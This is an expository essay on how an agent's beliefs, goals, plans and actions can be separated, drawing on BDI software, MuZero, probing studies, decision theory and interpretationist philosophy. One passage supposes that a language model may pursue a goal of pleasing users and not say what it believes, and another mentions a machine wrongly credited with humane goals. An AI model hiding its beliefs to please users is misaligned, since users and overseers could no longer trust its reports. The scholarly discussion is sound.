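Programmers can give an agent an explicit list of the plans it has adopted, so nobody has to infer from its moves whether it has settled on one. They can also keep its information and its goals in separate components. Such agents show that the parts can exist separately inside a machine. However, a machine may stop working well when someone changes only one part, as some of the strongest game-playing programs do.

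### A program with beliefs, goals and intentions

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software implements Bratman's theory of planning. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out the standard design in *BDI Agents* (1995). A BDI program has goals and a *belief store*, a database of what it currently takes to be true. It also has a *plan library* of recipes that a programmer wrote in advance, each with the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. The program's intentions are the recipes it has adopted but not yet finished.

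Suppose a BDI program controls the agent in the small grid and has the goal of reaching G. According to its belief store, the door is locked and there is a key. The library has two recipes for reaching G. One applies when the door is open and consists of walking there. The other applies when the door is locked and there is a key, and consists of fetching the key, opening the door and walking to G. The program runs in a loop:

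1. It looks for recipes that serve the goal and whose conditions hold according to the belief store. Only the recipe with the key qualifies.
2. It picks one of the qualifying recipes and adds it to its intentions.
3. It carries out the next step of an intention. "Fetch the key" is itself a goal with its own recipe, which produces the move LEFT.
4. It records any news in the belief store, drops intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible, and starts again.

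This program, like Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent, keeps trying to fetch the key after someone has unlocked the door, unless the programmer adds a rule for when to reconsider its plan. But a program that reconsiders its plan at every step may use up its time doing so.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991) measured this trade-off in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their agents worked in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear, and scored points by filling holes in time. A *bold* agent finished its plan before reconsidering what to do, and a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast.

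If planning takes as long as one move, a bold agent needs 11 units of time to reach a hole ten moves away, and a cautious agent needs 20. Only the bold agent can therefore fill a hole that lasts for 15 units. But if the hole vanishes after 3 units, the bold agent keeps walking for another 8 to where the hole was.

These agents differed only in how firmly they kept to their plans, which supports treating commitment as a separate part. A Humean could still describe commitment as a rule about when to think. Rao and Georgeff mention that decision theorists questioned whether an agent needs all three attitudes (belief, desire and intention), while multi-agent researchers doubted that three were enough.

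BDI software separates intentions more clearly than it separates the other parts. The basic design has no measure of how good an outcome is, so evaluation and preference consist only of the rule that picks among the qualifying recipes. Most BDI programs don't store their goals explicitly. The program also doesn't look ahead. The programmer put "fetch the key" before "open the door" because they knew what keys do, so part of the agent's understanding is built into its instructions for acting.

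### One move by MuZero

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, has numerical values and looks ahead, but has no lasting intentions. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to play three board games and 57 Atari video games. Its predecessor AlphaZero relied on a perfect simulator of the rules, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, while MuZero has to learn a model for itself. It consists of three learned functions and a search procedure:

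*s*⁰ = *h*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(**p**ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The function *h* turns what MuZero has observed so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state *s*⁰. The function *g* takes a hidden state and an imagined move *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state. The function *f* takes any hidden state and produces a policy **p** and a value *v*, which estimates the future reward from that state.

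To choose a move, MuZero imagines many short continuations. In each one it follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it hasn't yet examined, and then it evaluates that position. The score of a move is the average value found after it so far, plus a bonus that is large for moves the policy favours and shrinks as the search visits them. In a simplified version the bonus is P/(1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is the number of visits. Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3:

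| Continuation | Score of A | Score of B | Move explored | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.70 = 0.70 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 + 0.35 = 0.15 | 0 + 0.30 = 0.30 | B | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 | B | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 + 0.10 = 0.40 | B | 0.3 |

MuZero then picks its move at random, in proportion to the visits, so here it plays B with probability 3/4, although the policy alone favoured A. The real system runs 800 continuations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games.

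MuZero's parts are easy to match with the fourfold division. The functions *h* and *g* provide understanding, the rewards and values provide evaluation, the visit counts give a preference, and the final draw gives the action. The policy resembles a habit, because it produces a suggested move without looking ahead. MuZero has no intentions, since it starts a new search at every turn.

### What happens without the search

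Removing the search from a trained program shows how much looking ahead contributes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* with AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that was given the rules of Go. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated most probable. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games, so the version without search would have had practically no chance against the full program. The version without search was still rated close to the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144.

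MuZero depends less on search in most other games. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tested it on eight tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 per cent and full MuZero gets 100. The median score was 46.7 per cent for a version that looked only one step ahead, and 90.3 per cent for one that searched during training but not during play. Search during play greatly improved scores only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum.

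During training, the policy seems to learn much of what the search finds. By the end, it makes moves that look carefully planned without doing any planning at the time, much as an overtrained rat presses a lever without considering the food. If the goal changed, the policy on its own would probably carry on as before.

The components are also hard to use separately. *What model does MuZero learn? (2023)* describes a test in which MuZero searched with its learned model but without its policy to guide it. This partly worked in Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. One possible explanation is that the policy keeps the search away from moves for which the model is inaccurate.

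The value function has a similar weakness. Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero a perfect simulator and made it examine every move in turn instead of following its policy. Its performance collapsed, apparently because the values were unreliable for moves the policy rarely makes. So although MuZero has a distinct component for each job, it largely fails Sternberg's test, because replacing one component can make the others useless.

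This dependence comes from the training. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained *h*, *g* and *f* together to predict rewards, values and policies, and did not require the hidden state to match the real one. MuZero's understanding therefore covers only what mattered to the goal it was trained on. A model learned on the small grid could leave out the lamp that affects nothing, and it would then be no help if someone later gave MuZero the goal of switching the lamp on.

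Engineers accept such entanglement because it improves performance. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for policy and value. When Silver and colleagues merged the two, the program gained around 600 Elo points. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to both tasks benefiting from a shared representation.

### Three other ways to divide an agent

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, who write about AI safety, list four features of an agent: goals, situational awareness, planning capacity and implementation capacity. For example, a woman making tea wants a cup of tea, knows where the kettle is, can work out that she should go downstairs, and has hands and legs. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that the four features may be intertwined in a single agent, but say that different systems can supply them. A patient in a coma has wishes, and a doctor supplies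 the other three features.

They also argue that one can have capabilities without desires. A route planner can find the way to any address without wanting to go there, and someone can work out how a burglar would break into her house without wanting to burgle it. Perhaps an AI system could likewise plan well for its user's goals without having any of its own. However, they warn that developers who train a strong general planner may accidentally give it goals as well. A commenter on their essay expected arbitrary combinations of parts to work less well than parts that had developed together, and this happened with MuZero.

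Their "situational awareness" roughly matches understanding, but their "goals" cover both evaluation and preference, and their "planning capacity" combines predicting the results of acts with choosing between them. The biggest difference is that their list doesn't account for failures of action. A grid agent that ranks LEFT first and still outputs RIGHT has all four of their features.

Oliver Sourbut, another writer on AI safety, divides deliberation into proposing options, promoting some of them over others, and acting on the result. Promoting covers both evaluation and preference, and understanding has no step of its own because an agent may use it at any stage. Sourbut also considers when deliberation happens. An agent can act as if it had deliberated because the process that produced it included the deliberation and left it with good reflexes, as MuZero's training does for its policy.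 The other lists describe an agent at one moment, so they don't capture this difference.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, offers five dimensions along which agents vary, so that one agent can rank above another on some and below it on others:

- *Goal-directedness* is minimally a matter of seeking certain states in many situations. At a high level it requires separate representations of how good outcomes are and of which actions lead to them.
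- *Autonomy* is acting without someone else's prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- *Efficacy* is affecting the world without anyone else's help.
- *Planning* is making decisions that depend on one another over long periods.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons that one can reflect on.

Dung's account of high-level goal-directedness fits the fourfold division because it separates understanding from evaluation, as the experiments on rats do. His intentionality, which differs from intention in Bratman's sense, also requires beliefs that are fairly independent of the agent's motives and can combine with different motives. An agent therefore needs some separation of parts to score highly on intentionality. Autonomy and efficacy have no counterpart among the four parts, because they describe how the agent relates to its surroundings. A chatbot that acts only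 when someone writes to it is low on autonomy, however well it understands and evaluates.

### Planning in a network without labelled parts

Many modern agents are single networks that learn to turn observations into actions, with no component designed as a model or a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. Pushing a box into the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps.

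The experimenters trained probes on the network's activations to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square, and from which direction. They also trained probes to predict whether it would push a box off the square, and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the experimenters made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its predicted routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

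They then tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the agent towards the long one. The agent took the long route and solved the level in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 27.8 to 33.7 per cent with random directions. In similar levels where a box had a short and a long route to a target, the intervention worked in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases, compared with 4.1 to 31.5 per cent with random directions.

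This is good evidence that the network forms plans that guide its moves. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker. It consists mostly of examples in which the network appears to try a route, find it blocked and switch to another. The experiment also doesn't separate understanding from preference, because "a box will leave this square to the right" is both a prediction about the box and part of what the agent is going to do. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

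### What broad competence requires

The Sokoban network might have managed without a model of its game, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a model of its environment. Here, a "world model" is a set of estimates of P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term can mean anything from a video generator to a learned simulator.

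The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other, and with fixed probabilities and at least two actions. The agent receives a goal as input and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. Goals can consist of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and can offer a choice between sequences. For every such goal ψ, the agent's chance of success has to come within a fraction δ of the best possible:

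P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(ψ)

The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent will push it ten times, and must first commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. With *r* = 6, "more than 6" has a probability of 0.65 and is the better choice. With *r* = 7, "at most 7" is better, at 0.62. An optimal agent therefore switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*" as *r* goes from 6 to 7. From this switch, an observer can work out that the door opens on between 65 and 74 per cent of pushes. With a hundred pushes and a switch at 70, the range shrinks to about one percentage point. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

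An imperfect agent reveals less. If P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the door and an agent with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.23 when *n* = 11 and 0.07 when *n* = 101. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need a model. To open the door with its next action, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

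Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

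The theorem limits how independently understanding and action can vary. An agent that is badly wrong about what its actions do can't succeed at a wide range of long tasks. The 142-line table handles only one goal, so it isn't a counterexample.

But a much bigger table, with a line for every goal and history, could satisfy the theorem. It would contain the model only in the sense that an observer could work out the probabilities from its moves. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows that the information is in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore rules out one way for the parts to vary, but it doesn't show that they have distinct inner states.

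It also assumes that the agent's goals are known. If an agent disliked pushing doors and chose its bets accordingly, the method would report false probabilities, because it would treat a difference in evaluation as a difference in understanding. According to the theorem, broad competence requires an accurate model, but an agent can have an accurate model and still act badly, as in the collisions that Okcu and colleagues describe.

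## The view that the parts are ascribed to the whole agent

An observer can recover an agent's model of the world from its choices, as Richens and colleagues do, only if she knows the agent's goals. To recover the goals, she has to know what the agent believes. *Interpretationists* base their account of the mind on this mutual dependence. They hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that is best explained by ascribing them. If they are right, beliefs and desires belong to the agent as a whole, and an observer cannot establish one of them without ascribing others.

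Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. Applied to the grid with the key and the door, the definitions are roughly as follows. The agent desires to reach the goal if it tends to move in ways that would take it there if its beliefs were true. It believes that the cell on its right is open if it tends to move in ways that would satisfy its desires if that cell were open. Each definition refers to the other attitude, so an observer has to ascribe both at once.

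### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson approached the problem by imagining an interpreter among people whose language she doesn't know. A man says the same few words whenever it rains. If she knew what the words meant, she could tell what he believed, and if she knew what he believed, she could guess what the words meant. At first she knows neither, nor what he wants.

Marcia Cavell explains in her introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that his method for finding all three draws on the decision theories of Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey and adds a theory of meaning. The interpreter starts from the man's preferences for one sentence being true rather than another, which she can detect without understanding the sentences. From many such preferences she works out how probable and how desirable he takes each sentence to be, and from the circumstances in which his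 confidence rises and falls she works out what the sentences mean.

To translate the man at all, she has to follow what Davidson called the *principle of charity* and assume that he is largely consistent and largely right about what he can plainly see. If her translation has him saying "the sun is shining" in every downpour, she changes the translation. Davidson thought that a creature without a good deal of consistency would have no beliefs, because a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs. He allowed for local failures of consistency. To explain someone who judges that she ought to quit smoking but smokes anyway, he divided the mind into partly independent networks of attitudes.

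*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* points out that Davidson infers the link between belief and rationality from the constraints on a successful interpreter. This is a weak point in his argument. A detective may have to assume that the culprit left traces, but it doesn't follow that every culprit leaves them. Likewise, an interpreter may have to assume that a man is rational even if his mind is one she can't interpret. Davidson would ask what makes it true that the man has these uninterpretable beliefs.

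Interpretationism of this kind doesn't reduce the mind to behaviour. Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, writes that belief, desire and meaning can't be analysed in terms of one another, and that we can't expect to reduce them to anything behavioural or neurological. He also continued to think that beliefs and desires cause actions. Cavell reconciles these claims by saying that, for Davidson, mind and body differ only as schemes of classification. One event in a man's brain can be both a neural event and his coming to want rain, even if no neural category covers every case of wanting rain.

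Davidson was sceptical about computers, for a reason that still applies to some language models. In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator reads typed answers and tries to tell a computer from a person. She can't see which objects or events cause the computer's answers, so Davidson thought she couldn't tell whether it meant anything by them. An agent that moves around a grid gives an interpreter more evidence than a chatbot does, because she can compare its words with the grid. But Davidson also required a history of dealings with other speakers and with shared objects, and it is unclear whether training on text counts as one.

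Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism does not require an agent to have language. A chess program's next move can be predicted from its electronics or its design, but it is usually quicker to ask what a player who could see the board and wanted to win would do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*, and held that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires. The stance also works on a thermostat, but there it adds nothing to the observation that the heating comes on below 18 degrees. Dennett thought that the patterns the stance picks out are real, but that when two different ascriptions predict equally well, no deeper fact could make one of them the correct one.

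### Two people who accept the same bets

Such ties are easy to construct. A bookmaker offers Anna and Ben bets on tomorrow's weather. Anna gives rain a probability of 0.6, and a pound is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.3, but a pound is worth 3.5 times as much to him if it rains, because he will need a taxi.

| Bet | Value to Anna | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
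| Win £10 if it rains, lose £14 if it is dry | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 14 = 0.4 | 0.3 × 35 − 0.7 × 14 = 0.7 |
| Win £10 if it rains, lose £16 if it is dry | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4 | 0.3 × 35 − 0.7 × 16 = −0.7 |

They both accept the first bet and refuse the second. They will agree about every other bet on the weather too, because each one is worth exactly 1.75 times as much to Ben as to Anna. The expected utility formula uses probability and value only as a product, and for any positive numbers *c*(*s*),

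P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*) = [P(*s*)/*c*(*s*)] · [*c*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)]

One can therefore divide a state's probability by any number and multiply the values in that state by the same number. Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies every total by the same factor, so every choice stays the same.

Watching how the two respond to evidence doesn't help either. Suppose they both see dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before a dry day. Anna's odds on rain go from 3:2 to 3:1, and Ben's go from 3:7 to 6:7. Anna's odds are 3.5 times Ben's both before and after they see the clouds.

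In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences maximizes expected utility relative to exactly one set of probabilities. His proof is consistent with the example because he assumed that some outcomes are equally good in every state. If the observer decides that a pound is such an outcome, she will conclude that Ben gives rain a probability of 0.6. Her mistake is about what he values, and she can't correct it by observing any of his bets on the weather.

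### The same ambiguity without states and prizes

One might attribute this to Savage's framework, which separates the state of the world from the prize. Richard Jeffrey's theory makes no such separation and uses a single ranking of propositions by their average desirability, the quantity Lewis used in his proof. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave theorems on when such a ranking yields probabilities and desirabilities and how far it determines them.

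Write V(*A*) for the probability of *A* times its desirability, so that des(*A*) = V(*A*)/P(*A*). Now mix the two quantities:

P′(*A*) = *c*V(*A*) + *d*P(*A*)

V′(*A*) = *a*V(*A*) + *b*P(*A*)

Dividing the second by the first gives the new desirability:

des′(*A*) = (*a* · des(*A*) + *b*) / (*c* · des(*A*) + *d*)

If *ad* − *bc* is positive, des′ ranks all propositions exactly as des did. The new probabilities also have to be positive and add up to 1. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, a farmer's attitudes to her harvest can change like this:

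| Harvest | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Good | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

On the first description, the farmer thinks good and poor harvests are equally likely, and that a good one would be as good as a poor one would be bad. On the second, she thinks a good harvest is three times as likely as a poor one, but that a poor one would be three times as bad as a good one would be good. Both descriptions give the same ranking, even for combinations such as "the harvest will be good or poor", which has a desirability of 0 in both.

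In some cases the probabilities are unique. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes the unique and non-unique cases geometrically. If the farmer's desirabilities had no upper or lower limit, any *c* other than 0 in the formula for P′ would make some probability negative, so *c* would have to be 0 and P would not change. For agents whose desirabilities have an upper or lower limit, theorists need further information to make the probabilities unique, such as preferences about conditionals or direct judgements that one thing is more likely than another.

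Both examples assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Dropping this assumption opens a further gap. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives several ways of transforming an agent's probabilities, one of which replaces *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that certainty counts as 10 and impossibility as 1. Suppose an agent has these odd degrees of belief, multiplies each by the utility of the outcome, and then subtracts that utility once. The result is

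(9*p* + 1)*u* − *u* = 9*pu*

and the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary one would. An observer who sees only choices can't tell whether the agent has ordinary beliefs and the usual rule or odd beliefs and an odd rule.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the rule itself one of the unknowns. They are interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them, and they give the observer every advantage, supposing that she knows the person's whole policy π and so can predict every action. She has to split it into a reward function *R*, which gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy:

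*p*(*R*) = π

The planner includes the person's false beliefs and biases as well as her skill. In terms of the four parts, evaluation belongs to the reward, and the planner has to cover understanding and the step from preference to action.

Any reward function at all fits any policy, given a suitable planner. Three of the possible splits are especially simple, and each of them accounts for the grid agent's move into the wall:

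| Split | Reward | Planner | Why the agent moved RIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever the agent does in each state, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | Moving RIGHT in that cell was just what it wanted |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever it does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | It hated moving RIGHT and always does what it hates |
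| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces π whatever the reward is | It wanted nothing |

All three look silly, and one would expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does the opposite. They measure simplicity by K, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying one to the other, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table need only a few lines of code on top of the policy. Therefore, for every pair that fits,

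K(silly pair) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(*p*, *R*) + a little more

A true account of a person would probably be much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how much thinking of an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is a different size for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that the policy lacks this information, and they call the claim a conjecture. Another of their results doesn't depend on that conjecture. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, so do their negatives. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish what a person wants from what she wants to avoid.

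The argument depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible name, but only if one already knew the true pair. A second reservation is that the shortest program for a skilled agent's policy may well contain something like a goal and a search for ways to reach it. The indifferent split keeps this goal but counts it as part of the planner. So simplicity may still help an observer find the structure in an agent's behaviour, but not decide which piece of it to call the reward. This choice matters in practice, because a machine that served people according to the anti-rational split would give them whatever they most wanted to avoid.

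Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational or as a likely thing to want. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share some such assumptions. Davidson's charity seems to be an example. It excludes the anti-rational split because that agent is very bad at getting what it wants. According to Cavell, Davidson also thought that understanding another person presumes many shared values, and this excludes the perfectly rational split, because hardly anyone values bumping into one particular wall. But assuming shared values is much riskier with a machine. If Bostrom is right that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a charitable interpreter could credit a machine with humane goals that it doesn't have.

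### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical version of Dennett's test, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues some goal than by guessing at random.

The observer first needs to know what pursuing a goal would look like. Perfect pursuit is too much to ask, so MacDermott and colleagues use a range of imaginary agents of varying competence, each as random as it can be while still achieving a given average utility. For a single decision *d* in a situation *s*, the imaginary agents follow the rule

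π_β(*d* | *s*) ∝ exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*])

When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The score of a real policy π is its fit with the best-matching imaginary agent, minus its fit with random choice among *n* options:

MEG(π) = max_β E_π[ln π_β(*d* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*)]

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes to it 80 per cent of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1. The imaginary agent that fits best also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so the average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and an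 agent always scores 0 for a goal that its decisions can't affect.

An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. This could bring back the perfectly rational split, because some utility function rewards exactly what the agent does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions over results, not over the agent's actions. They remark that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell us little. Their measure still allows the anti-rational split, since a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for wanting it, with a negative β. They mention a version of the measure that would give this mouse a negative score.

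One experiment placed an agent on a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff and a wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As the researchers enlarged the goal region, the best policy's goal-directedness score for the official goal fell, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score stayed high when a computer searched for a utility function instead. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its path better than the official goal did.

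MEG gives a definite answer by assuming a planner, the slightly random maximizer described above. The observer also has to choose the variables and use a model of how actions lead to results. As a result, a failure of understanding can look like indifference. A mouse that badly wants cheese but confuses left and right half the time will score 0, as if it didn't care. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not evidence against it. They also think that looking inside the system might one day show which variables it cares about, and whether it would still care about them in new circumstances.

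### Looking for the parts inside

*Representational realists* would say that Anna and Ben differ whatever they bet. For Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, believing that it will rain requires an inner state that represents rain and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Nicholas Shea develops such a view in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Roughly, he holds that an inner state represents something if the state correlates with that thing or mirrors its structure, and if the system uses this relation to do what evolution or learning has shaped the system to do. In the grid, a state that varies with whether the door is locked would count as a representation if the agent had learned to use it to decide whether to fetch the key.

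Lookup tables are the realist's best example. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would pass any behavioural test within that length, but most people hesitate to say that it thinks. The 142-line table for the key-and-door grid is a much smaller example of the same kind. If an interpretationist finds that goals and beliefs predict this small table's moves, she has little reason to deny that it has them. She can reply that Block's table would be too big to build, and that anything able to hold a long conversation in our world must have a more compact way of doing it.

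Realists gain a new kind of evidence for breaking ties, but they still have to say what makes an inner quantity a belief. If a number in Ben's head goes up when he hears the forecast and is unaffected by the price of taxis, it is natural to call it his probability of rain. That name describes the number's role in how he responds and acts, so realists and interpretationists often run similar experiments.

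### What the two views imply about language models

Goldstein and Levinstein apply both views to language models. They first ask whether the models represent the world, and argue that the models meet five conditions philosophers have proposed for representation: the inner states carry information, cause behaviour, take part in recognizable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. One of their main examples is a small model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Training could also select for such representations, because a model that tracks what a text is about will predict the next word better.

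Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure whether language models have beliefs and desires. The biggest obstacle on either view is that a small change in wording can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different ways of serving one goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today has no interest in the poem that another wrote yesterday. Or the model might have a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply shows how much freedom an interpreter has in choosing which attitudes to ascribe, since she can explain almost any set of inconsistent statements by adding a desire to please and leaving the beliefs unchanged.

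They find better evidence for interpretationism in agents that write software. Such an agent splits a large task into smaller ones, tests its code and changes its plan when something fails, which is naturally described in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the specification. They also raise objections. The first two are that the user sets the goal and that each session starts without memories. Neither seems decisive, since an employee's tasks also come from someone else and a developer can give an agent a file for notes. The third is more serious. Training and instructions may give a model competing tendencies with no clear order among them, and the interpreter would then have no single set of desires to ascribe.

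Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have inner representations, but leave open whether the models have dispositions to act that are stable enough for belief and desire. They think the question will be easier for a representationalist to answer, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but less behavioural evidence than they have for humans.

### The case for starting from behaviour

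Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this access will help as much as Goldstein and Levinstein expect. They describe the usual method as a checklist. Researchers find a candidate inner state and call it a belief if it has the features that beliefs are supposed to have. For example, the state might have to be mostly accurate, fit with other such states, occur across many topics and guide what the model does.

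Their best objection is that other attitudes can pass the same checks. A barrister may *accept* that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly in court, without believing it. What she accepts guides her actions, fits with much else she says and may well be true. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by looking at what happens in other settings. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the practical stakes change, while her acceptance may vanish when she leaves the courtroom. A probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones doesn't test for this difference.

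There is also evidence that probes can pick up something other than what they were meant to find. Friedman and Duede report that one probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", although later work has had more success. In the Othello model, probe results depended heavily on whether researchers labelled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe for truth might instead have found what experts widely believe, if its training sentences didn't include cases where the two differ.

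Friedman and Duede compare this with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. Researchers first have to see birds flying, and can then ask what feathers contribute. For language models, Friedman and Duede propose systematically varying the training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available, and the length of the preceding conversation. They also want *severe* tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the feature in question. In a study they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models for their opinion on matters such as banning single-use plastics and recorded whether they then picked disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted. This finding is useful to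 anyone planning to rely on a model through a long conversation, even if they haven't settled whether the model believes anything.

The objection is strong against the checklist but much weaker against examining the agent's internal states. An experimenter could use a probe to test for acceptance by raising the stakes, changing the evidence, and tracking the internal state through both changes. Friedman and Duede themselves say that findings about mechanisms can contribute to the account. Their own proposal is also limited, because observing more settings will separate belief from desire only if the experimenter can assume something about which of the two each change of setting affects. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument knows what the agent would do in every situation and still can't find out what it wants.

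### Changes that would tell Anna from Ben

The bookmaker could pay out next month, when tomorrow's weather will no longer matter. A pound would then be worth the same to Ben whether or not it rained, and he would risk only £4.29 to win £10 on rain, while Anna would still risk £15. The bookmaker has to assume that the delay changes how much the money is worth to Ben but not how likely he thinks rain is. The experiments in which rats were made ill after eating a food rely on the same kind of assumption.

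He could also change their beliefs, provided he set them to a known level. The dark clouds did not distinguish Anna from Ben because they multiplied both people's odds of rain by the same factor. If a forecaster they both trusted completely gave a 90 per cent chance of rain, they would both adopt that figure. Anna would then risk up to £90 to win £10, and Ben up to £315. This works only if their trust is complete, because someone who valued money as Anna does would also risk £315 if she put the chance of rain at 97 per cent after hearing the forecast.

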